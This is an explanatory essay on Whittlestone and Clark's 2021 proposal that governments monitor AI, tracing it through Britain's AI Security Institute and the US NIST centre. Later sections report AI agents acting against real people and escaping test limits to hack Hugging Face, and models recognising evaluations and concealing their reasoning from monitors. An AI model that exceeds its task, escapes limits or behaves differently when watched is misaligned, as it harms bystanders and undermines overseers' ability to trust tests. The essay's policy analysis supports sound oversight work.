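# Whittlestone and Clark's case that governments should monitor AI development

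## The 2021 paper and its argument

In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published the working paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The paper proposes that governments build their own permanent capacity to measure artificial intelligence. Officials would track what AI systems can do, where organisations use them and how they affect people.

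Few laws dealt specifically with AI at the time. The technology site VentureBeat reported in the week the paper appeared that the European Union had proposed safeguards for "high-risk" systems but not yet adopted them. China was drafting rules for recommendation algorithms, Amsterdam and Helsinki had opened public registers of algorithms, and several US federal bills had stalled.

### The authors

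Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and came to AI from behavioural science. During a doctorate in that field, Whittlestone spent a year part-time at the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, and advised government departments on machine learning. Officials there were keen to use tools whose abilities they did not really understand. In an April 2021 interview for CSER's *Meet the Researcher*, Whittlestone already described an information asymmetry, or gap in knowledge, between the people who develop AI and those who try to govern it. Whittlestone suggested improving governments' capacity to monitor progress.

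Clark had been a technology journalist and then policy director of OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. *Jack Clark*, a short biography from the Washington think tank ITIF, also lists Clark as co-chair of the AI Index, a Stanford project that publishes statistics on AI, and of an OECD working group on computing power. Clark had publicly described an early version of the monitoring idea in 2019.

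Clark was therefore asking governments to measure an industry in which he was a founder. The VentureBeat article did not mention this and introduced him only as OpenAI's former policy director. The paper's acknowledgements also thank Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who discussed the work or commented on drafts. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is relevant to the paper's discussion of what companies would have to disclose.

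### From slow rules to continuous measurement

Whittlestone and Clark's argument starts from the fact that companies develop and deploy AI faster than legislators can write rules for it. They connect this to a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young and people could still steer it, they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's passage in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

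Whittlestone and Clark next argue that governments lack timely information. Governments act late partly because they learn about developments late, often from a scandal or from the companies themselves. If ignorance is half of Collingridge's dilemma, a government that learns earlier gains some time to act while the technology is still easy to control.

The third and most practical premise is that much of the information already exists. AI researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, shared tests with published scores, such as ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs or SuperGLUE for language. They publish quickly and openly, and a reader can often work out from a paper how much computing power an experiment took. Even simple counts of papers are useful. The AI Index found that computer vision made up 31.7 per cent of the AI papers posted to the field's main preprint server in 2020.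 Whittlestone and Clark suggest that a government following such figures could have anticipated commercial face recognition and funded research on its biases sooner. However, they made this claim in hindsight, when everyone knew which of the many busy subfields had turned out to matter.

Whittlestone and Clark conclude from these premises that governments should routinely and continuously collect data on AI, much as statistical offices collect inflation figures.

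Clark had been less confident about the available data a year earlier. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), he compared AI to a car industry that had never agreed on horsepower, so that one maker advertised "foxpower" and another "flypower". He also warned against relying on any single score, because a system can do well on average and still fail badly for one group of people. The data are plentiful but often not comparable, and making them comparable is a large part of the work that the 2021 paper proposes for governments.

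Whittlestone and Clark base their argument on two definitions. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. This is a usefully low standard, which even a rough count of the AI systems used in hospitals would meet. They define monitoring as repeating a measurement over time, so that changes become visible and can inform policy.

### The example of face recognition

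To illustrate the difference, the paper begins with a well-known audit, *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first assembled a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type, because the standard sets consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people. The systems misjudged up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no help from the companies, since they used the products as any software developer could, but they measured the systems only once and on one task.

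The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, ran a far larger test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police mugshots, a collection no university could have assembled. Rates of false positives, where an algorithm takes two different people for the same person, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Rates of false negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of one person, usually differed by a factor of less than three.

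Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests of this kind to be ongoing because AI products keep changing. If a vendor adds new photographs to a face recognition system, or retrains it on groups it used to miss, last year's result no longer describes the system the police are using. A rule that caps bias at an agreed level is therefore enforceable only if somebody keeps testing the system.

The example is less tidy than this progression from audit to agency to permanent testing suggests. Grother and colleagues point out that Gender Shades did not evaluate face recognition, because sorting faces into two categories and matching a face to an identity are different tasks that use different algorithms. Their own study did not, strictly, measure deployed systems (those already on sale or in use), which Whittlestone and Clark most want governments to monitor. Developers submitted the algorithms as prototypes,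 and NIST stresses that it does not test the finished commercial products.

NIST's testing was also closer to monitoring than the contrast suggests. According to the agency's programme page, *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), the tests run continuously and a developer may enter a new algorithm every four months. NIST published a further report on demographic differences in 2022, and its *FRTE Demographics* lists them by algorithm in a table last updated in March 2025. In this one field, something close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed exists, though it covers only the algorithms that developers choose to submit.

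### What governments would watch, and why

Whittlestone and Clark divide monitoring into two parts. In the first, governments would check deployed systems for bias, for reliability outside the conditions they were built for, and for harm. In the second, they would track new capabilities that have not yet reached the market, using benchmark scores, publication counts, and inputs to AI development such as computing power, data, funding and skilled people. Inputs can give earlier warning than results. Whittlestone and Clark note that computer vision companies had gone from training on millions of images to billions, a change that an outsider could see before any product went on sale.

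Whittlestone and Clark also show how to get more from existing tests. Researchers had made harder variants of ImageNet, one of natural photographs that AI systems tend to mislabel and another of cartoons, sculptures and other renderings of familiar things. If scores rise faster on the original than on the variants, capability is improving faster than reliability, and a government could direct research money accordingly.

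Later in 2021, Clark tried out the second half of the programme with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They published a prototype that combined a map of the scientific literature with benchmark results, and applied it to three topics: recognising a speaker's voice, generating images, and re-identifying a person from one camera to the next. *Upgrading AI Measurement for the 21st Century*, CSET's introduction to the report on the prototype, makes the same distinction between the US government's periodic tests and a system that runs continuously. It also cites a forerunner, a US intelligence research programme called FUSE, which tried from 2010 to 2017 to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents. The ambition for governments to monitor research continuously therefore predated 2021, and Clark's prototype was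 deliberately more modest than FUSE.

Whittlestone and Clark list six uses for the information:

- **Checking compliance.** Regulators could test whether deployed systems obey the rules, and go on obeying them after each update.
- **Ranking products.** A public index of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, on the model of the US Energy Star label, would inform buyers and embarrass laggards.
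- **Impact assessment.** Agreed measures of safety and fairness would give assessors a common method, which they lacked.
- **Comparing countries.** Governments could see where their own research is strong or weak.
- **Directing research money.** A field with many papers and little progress on its benchmarks may need help; one with fast progress and few papers may be a bargain.
- **Early warning.** For language models, more computing power in training tends to mean more capability, so watching who uses large amounts of it shows who is likely to build powerful systems next.

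Several of these do more than gather information. Whittlestone and Clark say they want governments to gain influence as well, and the rankings are meant to change what companies do.

Because the whole would be hard to build at once, they propose eight pilot projects.

| Policy need | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Reduce harmful bias | Survey AI datasets for whom they leave out; fund new data to fill the gaps |
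| Judge national competitiveness | Analyse publications and technical results to find strengths and weaknesses |
| Follow progress in areas that matter to policy | Hold competitions, for example on industrial robots or flaws in vision systems |
| Speed up commercial use | Pay for better assessment methods in valuable areas |
| Anticipate changes in jobs | Track AI deployed for economically important tasks |
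| Know about harms | Record concrete cases nationally |
| Understand adoption by sector | Count deployed systems in each sector |
| Know whom to regulate | Track who controls talent, computing power and data |

Two of the eight directly serve economic growth, and the paper is meant to appeal to finance and industry ministries as much as to safety regulators. None involves pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it, although such testing later became the centre of Britain's effort.

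### Why inside government

Whittlestone and Clark do not expect civil servants to do all of this themselves. Universities and contractors could do much of the work, but governments should set the direction and make the core decisions. One reason is that outside projects, such as the indexes of national AI strength that think tanks and companies already published, can end when a sponsor loses interest and have no access to a government's own data. Another is that people who run the tests come to understand the technology, and are then available to help when ministers want to write rules for it.

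The third reason is capture, the tendency of an industry to gain control of its own oversight. Whittlestone and Clark warn that if governments stay out while others set the standards for assessing AI, companies will end up assessing their own systems. Collingridge had a related worry about who gets to be the expert. Genus and Stirling recount his example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

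*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that public comments bring to US federal agencies. It found that businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters, and that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is some reassurance that industry does not dominate the published evidence on AI, but we learn little from it about knowledge that companies hold and nobody submits as a comment, which is the kind the 2021 proposal was meant to supply.

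Whittlestone and Clark warn that a government body could also fail. A ministry might set up a measurement unit with no real connection to the departments making decisions, and the unit might then produce figures that nobody needs. To avoid this, they recommend that each early project answer a question that a particular part of government has already asked. The rest of their advice is less specific. A government could start by giving an existing team extra money or, more ambitiously, create a new department, and they leave that choice to later talks with policymakers.

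### The limits, and three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark say in a footnote that they do not want governments to have privileged access to company information. Governments would examine systems with the same access as a customer. They also do not want officials to gather new datasets that might invade people's privacy. However, in discussing national security, they acknowledge that some monitoring would draw on classified data, or on confidential information about emerging threats that companies and governments share privately.

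The two statements are consistent if the footnote gives the general rule and security is an exception. But the exception covers only sharing and doesn't require companies to share anything, so governments can't examine an unreleased system unless its developer chooses to show it to them. Customer-level access was enough for Gender Shades because the faults were in products already on sale. It is much less useful for early warning, since the system of most interest may not have customers yet. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could restrain advanced AI, asks for far more, including mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protection for whistleblowers. It argues that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. The 2021 paper asks for nothing that a company would find hard to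 accept, which made its proposal easier to adopt but left unreleased systems as its largest gap.

The authors close by predicting what would happen over the coming years if governments did not take up the proposal:

1. Private interests would take advantage of the missing infrastructure to deploy AI with negative externalities, that is, harms that fall on people outside the transaction, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
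2. The information asymmetry between governments and companies would widen. Deployments would catch policymakers by surprise, and they would legislate in a hurry and without understanding.
3. Others would fill the gap, most likely measurement schemes that the private sector funds and that serve commercial interests over civic ones.

### From information to action

In *About*, on his personal website, Clark states a belief that goes further than the paper. He writes that "by solving these information asymmetries, we will naturally build the infrastructures" that keep a changing society stable. The word "naturally" is doubtful, because a government can know about a harm and still do nothing if it lacks the legal powers, the money, or the will to confront a large employer.

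Genus and Stirling complain that readers often reduce Collingridge's remedy to monitoring and correcting errors. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to undo, and to manage entrenchment, the process by which everything around a technology comes to depend on it. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal addresses the half of his dilemma that concerns ignorance of a technology's effects. The other half is the difficulty of changing a technology once it is entrenched. Even if a monitoring unit reports, correctly and on time, that a hiring system discriminates, the system will be hard to change if half the employers in the country already rely on it.

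There is decent evidence that measurement can change what companies do even without a law. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the systems of the three companies that Gender Shades had named (IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii). Within seven months of the original audit, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still misjudged 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. Nobody had tested those two earlier, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much they would have improved under the same pressure. But the pattern suggests that publicity and the fear of looking worse than a competitor drove the improvements. This favours the paper's proposal for public rankings, since a confidential briefing to a minister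 would not have the same effect.

Measurement can also be an excuse for delaying regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall how calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. An industry that wants to avoid rules has good reason to welcome a monitoring programme instead. Casper and colleagues still want governments to collect evidence, and think the first aim of regulation should be to learn about the risks. Their position is close to the 2021 proposal, but they would use regulation to get the evidence, whereas Whittlestone and Clark mostly would not.

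A more basic objection is that there may be less to find out than the talk of information asymmetry implies. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, grants that regulated companies usually know more than their regulators, but argues that even AI developers are still learning what their systems can do. The paper, written for the American Enterprise Institute about European and US rules, does not mention the 2021 paper. It borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which can be measured, and uncertainty, which cannot. By Howell's count, the EU's AI Act uses the word "risk" 767 times, and it mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense. If Howell is right, a government that collected everything the companies know would still be uncertain about what their systems can do.

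Whittlestone and Clark partly answer this by arguing that governments can pay for new measures instead of relying on existing ones. These could include recordings of regional accents to test speech recognition, or shared testing grounds where a system must perform in many different settings. A good test can reveal an ability or a fault that the developer had missed, so both the government and the developer learn from it. In that respect, Howell's point even strengthens the case for governments to run their own tests rather than only ask companies what they know.

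But someone has to devise a test first, and some things are hard to test. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of robotics, where laboratories cannot easily compare results, physical trials are expensive and the hardware breaks. Amazon ran an annual contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped it. Whittlestone and Clark understand that it did so because progress had disappointed the company. Five years after their paper, *The Closing Window* still describes the study of how AI might cause serious harm as in its early stages, and benchmarks as often missing the abilities that matter.

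Howell thinks regulators should instead hire people who know how the industries using AI work and who can make sound decisions from experience when data is lacking. Whittlestone and Clark come close to this view when they write that the indirect benefits of monitoring, chiefly expertise within government, may exceed the direct ones. But they expect officials to gain that expertise by measuring things, whereas Howell expects officials to have it when they are hired and to get by on "what little tangible information is available".

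## Britain: from the proposal to the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models, often before their developers release them. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI is the closest Britain has come to the permanent measuring capacity that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, but the documents are not enough evidence to credit them with its creation.

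### How far the paper's influence can be traced

The best evidence of the 2021 paper's influence is *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London. The report takes its definitions of measurement and monitoring from the paper and cites it in footnotes. Elliot Jones, the main author, also reused the paper's comparison with inflation statistics, its idea of public fairness rankings and its prediction that uninformed governments would legislate in haste, though he gave no footnote where he repeated the prediction. A government department paid for the work through UKRI, the national research funder, but the conclusions were not official policy.

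By then the paper's premise that much of the information was already public had weakened. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Jones also found that existing AI trackers were fragile because some relied on volunteers and news reports and others on whatever companies chose to disclose. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore went further than Whittlestone and Clark, suggesting that government could compel disclosure where companies did not volunteer it. It urged three pilot projects: a national public repository of harms from AI, regular tracking of computing power, and a request that companies tell the government before starting large training runs.

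By 2022, Whittlestone had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. She and her colleagues there submitted evidence to a government review of Britain's computing needs. In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government suggested monitoring the computing power that companies use to train large models. The submission may have contributed to this suggestion, but the similarity alone does not show that it did.

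Matt Clifford, a technology investor, is another personal connection between the paper and the British government. Whittlestone and Clark thank him in their acknowledgements, and he interviewed them. He later advised the Prime Minister on AI and became chair of ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's new lobbying job at Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls his plan to stay on at ARIA "a clear conflict of interest". Neither the letter nor AISI's founding document credits him with bringing the paper's argument into government.

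The institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), does not cite the paper, but its reasoning is very similar. AISI's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The department wrote of large "insight gaps" between industry and government, and expected evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) to serve as an early warning system. But it gave a different origin for the effort. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

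The dates also limit what the Ada Lovelace Institute can have contributed. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced by the government in April 2023, three months before *Keeping an eye on AI* came out. Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce and then AISI. He had for years co-written the *State of AI Report*, a private annual survey of the field, and did not need the 2021 paper to see the value of tracking AI. The department did name the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work on AI's social effects AISI would build on, so an indirect influence is possible. On the evidence, though, the 2021 paper and AISI are linked only by resemblance and some personal connections.

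### A plan for reporting before release

In June 2023 the Prime Minister announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government early access to their models. Four days later Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, argued that access would not be enough. After interviewing policy researchers, civil servants and staff at leading AI companies, they proposed that companies voluntarily file "training run reports" on their largest or most general models.

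A company would file its first report before training began, ideally at least a month ahead, and add to it during training and before and after release. One half of the report would cover the model's purpose and capabilities, including which evaluations the company had run and what they had found, such as any ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons design. The other half would cover how much computing power the company used, on how many chips of which type, for how long, and where.

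Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why officials would need the reports even if they could try the model themselves. Companies run some evaluations that the government lacks the skill to repeat. Officials cannot learn some facts, such as the amount of computing power, by using the finished model. And companies can report on a model before it is finished.

This goes well beyond the customer-level access proposed in the 2021 paper, and makes that paper's exception for confidential security information the main channel. Reporting would still be voluntary. Mulani and Whittlestone thought compulsory or duplicate reporting might reduce the amount and quality of what companies disclosed. They also worried that leaks could help competitors or criminals, and that a company might avoid running a test if it had to report a bad result. They therefore suggested assurances about how officials would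 use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability.

The proposed team consisted of one policy manager and two experts. The government instead created AISI, a much larger organisation whose work centred on direct access to models. Its founding document contains no scheme for reporting training runs. It mentions only that AISI could support a process for companies to disclose information about their systems where regulators did not already have one.

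### What the institute does

AISI is a research body inside a government ministry. It has no regulatory powers, does not certify models as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set four priorities for its evaluations:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, for example in cybercrime or biology
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
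- the strength of the safeguards that developers put on their models
- abilities that could lead to humans losing control, such as deceiving an operator or copying itself

The taskforce began with £100 million, and the government promised to continue its 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, if the need remained. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, ministers added £120 million for AISI in October 2026 and £100 million for a separate laboratory on biological threats. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has attracted skilled technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Other countries' institutes and independent testers use Inspect, AISI's free software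 for running evaluations.

Whittlestone and Clark hoped for this expertise. Ministers have also given AISI more money, so it does not look like the isolated measurement body they feared.

Testing at this level can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations, well outside their assigned task. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Whittlestone and Clark did not discuss this danger and had little reason to, since their main example was face recognition.

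### When a measurement becomes monitoring

By repeating its cyber tests, AISI can track how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Through most of 2025, AISI put the gap in cyber ability at six to ten months. More recently, it reported on its website that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

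The two figures together suggest that the gap between open and closed models is closing, which ministers could not have seen from a single figure. This matters because a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open one that people have already downloaded. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before the same ability is freely available. The trend is tentative, however, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

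AISI also tracks how far models get through a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The reported average rose from 1.7 steps in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026, and the best single run completed 22. No run in that period reached the end, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have shown no change.

Models have improved considerably since February 2026, so the figures do not show what they can do now. Progress in a simulation also does not show that a model could break into a well-defended organisation. But the series still counts as monitoring in Whittlestone and Clark's sense.

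### What Britain left out

AISI covers a narrow part of the 2021 proposal in great depth. It mostly studies the abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often before they go on sale. Whittlestone and Clark were at least as interested in ordinary products already in use.

| Proposed in 2021 | Britain by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow capabilities that matter for security | AISI's main work |
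| Build technical expertise in government | Done, through AISI |
| Test deployed systems for bias | An AISI priority in 2023; absent from the work its website now features |
| Anticipate changes in jobs | A government assessment in January 2026, separate from AISI's model tests |
| Record concrete harms nationally | No mandatory incident reporting |
| Track who controls computing power | Raised in the 2023 white paper; no sign of a regular system |
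| Rank products publicly | No equivalent of an Energy Star label |

The founding document listed a process for academics and the public to report harms, and the collection of data on how people use AI, only as possible additions. Three years later Britain still had no mandatory incident reporting, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. After OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Onwurah had asked the minister in her September letter what reporting rules applied.

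Britain does not seem to have the national repository that the Ada Lovelace Institute urged, or regular government tracking of the computing power used for AI. Both would have been cheap compared with AISI, but they would have required companies, hospitals and employers to report information, whereas AISI needed the cooperation of only a handful of developers.

### Testing by consent

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable but listed ten gaps in the British system. The gaps include the lack of a legal power to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a release. If AISI concludes that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it.

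Keeping AISI out of enforcement can reasonably be defended on the grounds that companies may be franker with researchers who cannot fine them. Mulani and Whittlestone thought something similar about voluntary reporting. But that is a reason to give enforcement powers to a different body rather than to nobody.

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a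 model. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive was calling on governments to slow frontier AI development.

The US government reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) read the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Even so, British testing turned out to depend on a foreign government's consent as well as the companies'.

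A British law would help only partly, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then simply release it there later. The White House's request would not have blocked the customer-level access that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, since anybody can test a product once it is on sale. AISI gets access to models earlier than that, but others can refuse it.

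Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI can no longer count on privileged access and suggest that it do more work that does not require such access. For example, it could help British testing firms to meet a common standard or develop ways to verify what AI agents have done. This work would keep AISI useful during a dispute, but the government would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

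AISI also does not publish everything it finds. Its founding document includes a promise to share results "as appropriate", and caution is reasonable because a full account of how a model helped with an attack could serve as instructions. AISI does publish research, trends across models and accounts of its own accidents. But outsiders cannot judge how often it found a serious problem or what the developer did about it. Developers therefore feel less of the public pressure that seems to have worked after Gender Shades.

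### Models that may recognise a test

The hardest problem for AISI is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, and more legal power would not solve it. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave in ordinary use.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure does not show that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To find out, testers need to compare these cases with ones where the model has no such suspicion, and there are now few of those.

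Testers have usually detected a model's awareness that it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. That method is getting weaker. The AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A future model might therefore mention tests less often without being any less aware of them.

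The problem is less severe for tests of ability. A model cannot complete a difficult task by pretending, so a high score shows at least that much ability. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back or the testers may not have elicited its full ability. AISI's founding document warned that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do.

AISI has used the method that Whittlestone and Clark recommended to study whether human oversight of AI is eroding. In May 2026 it set out how this might happen, and it then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They use "monitoring" more narrowly than Whittlestone and Clark, to mean watching an AI agent closely enough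 to catch it when it does something wrong. The two meanings are connected, because a government that cannot interpret a model's behaviour under test will learn less from repeating the test.

One remedy is to gather more evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected AISI to draw on usage data and incident reports for some of its evaluations of released models. These records would show what models do when customers use them, but Britain does not yet require anyone to report them.

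## The United States: NIST, CAISI and economic statistics

### Anthropic's request for $15 million

In April 2023 Anthropic asked Congress for an extra $15 million to expand AI measurement at NIST, whose face-recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had used as an example. Its memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), cites their 2021 paper to support its claim that the government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind the technology. Clark lists the funding campaign among his efforts to advance the monitoring idea. This is the best-documented American link to the paper, but it doesn't show why Congress acted as it did.

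Anthropic reviewed NIST's past budgets and found that the agency last got everything it requested for AI in the 2020 budget, which added 12 posts. Staffing levelled off from the start of 2022, and NIST's requests shrank from an extra $25 million for 2021 to an extra $5 million for 2024. In its memo, Anthropic asked for 22 new posts, enough to double the AI staff. NIST had already requested about half of those posts and a third of the money, so Anthropic was in effect asking for 11 people and $10 million more than the agency had.

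Anthropic called the idea "shovel ready" in its accompanying announcement, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), in contrast to proposals for new federal agencies or a pause in AI development. It wanted NIST to build a voluntary testbed for language models, based on the face-recognition programme, where developers could find risks before release and compare their systems with others. Anthropic also wanted NIST to check whether existing evaluations were scientifically valid, a concern similar to Clark's complaint in 2020 that AI had no agreed measure equivalent to horsepower.

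In March 2024 Congress provided $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a new body that the memo had not proposed. Something similar to the testbed followed only in July 2026, when another part of NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation. This programme grades models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps private (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), so developers cannot train their models on the test questions.

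### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration had announced the institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, without regulatory powers. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, it also worked with Britain's AISI to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

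In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). The centre stayed in NIST and kept its testing work, but became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to suit the president's preferred term for AI.

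The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is narrower than the 2021 proposal in some ways and broader in others. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, concentrating on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses and studies how widely people use them. The mandate does not include bias, the 2021 paper's main example. The centre must also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits poorly with its job of measuring those companies' products impartially.

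More developers have agreed to testing since the centre changed its name. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*.

The centre has been less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

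Control over the centre has also been moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would go to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Whittlestone and Clark had worried about a measurement unit being too remote from decision-makers, and the move would bring the two together. But critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

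### Comparing American and Chinese models

One of the six uses that Whittlestone and Clark listed was comparing countries, and the centre's most detailed published work does this. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

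The next DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), measured more carefully how far the Chinese models were behind American ones. It used a method from school examinations, where pupils differ in ability and questions in difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The centre estimated every θ and δ from the test results, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then looked for the date when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

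The answer was about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published results had suggested a lag of about two months. Some scores show where the difference came from:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
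| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
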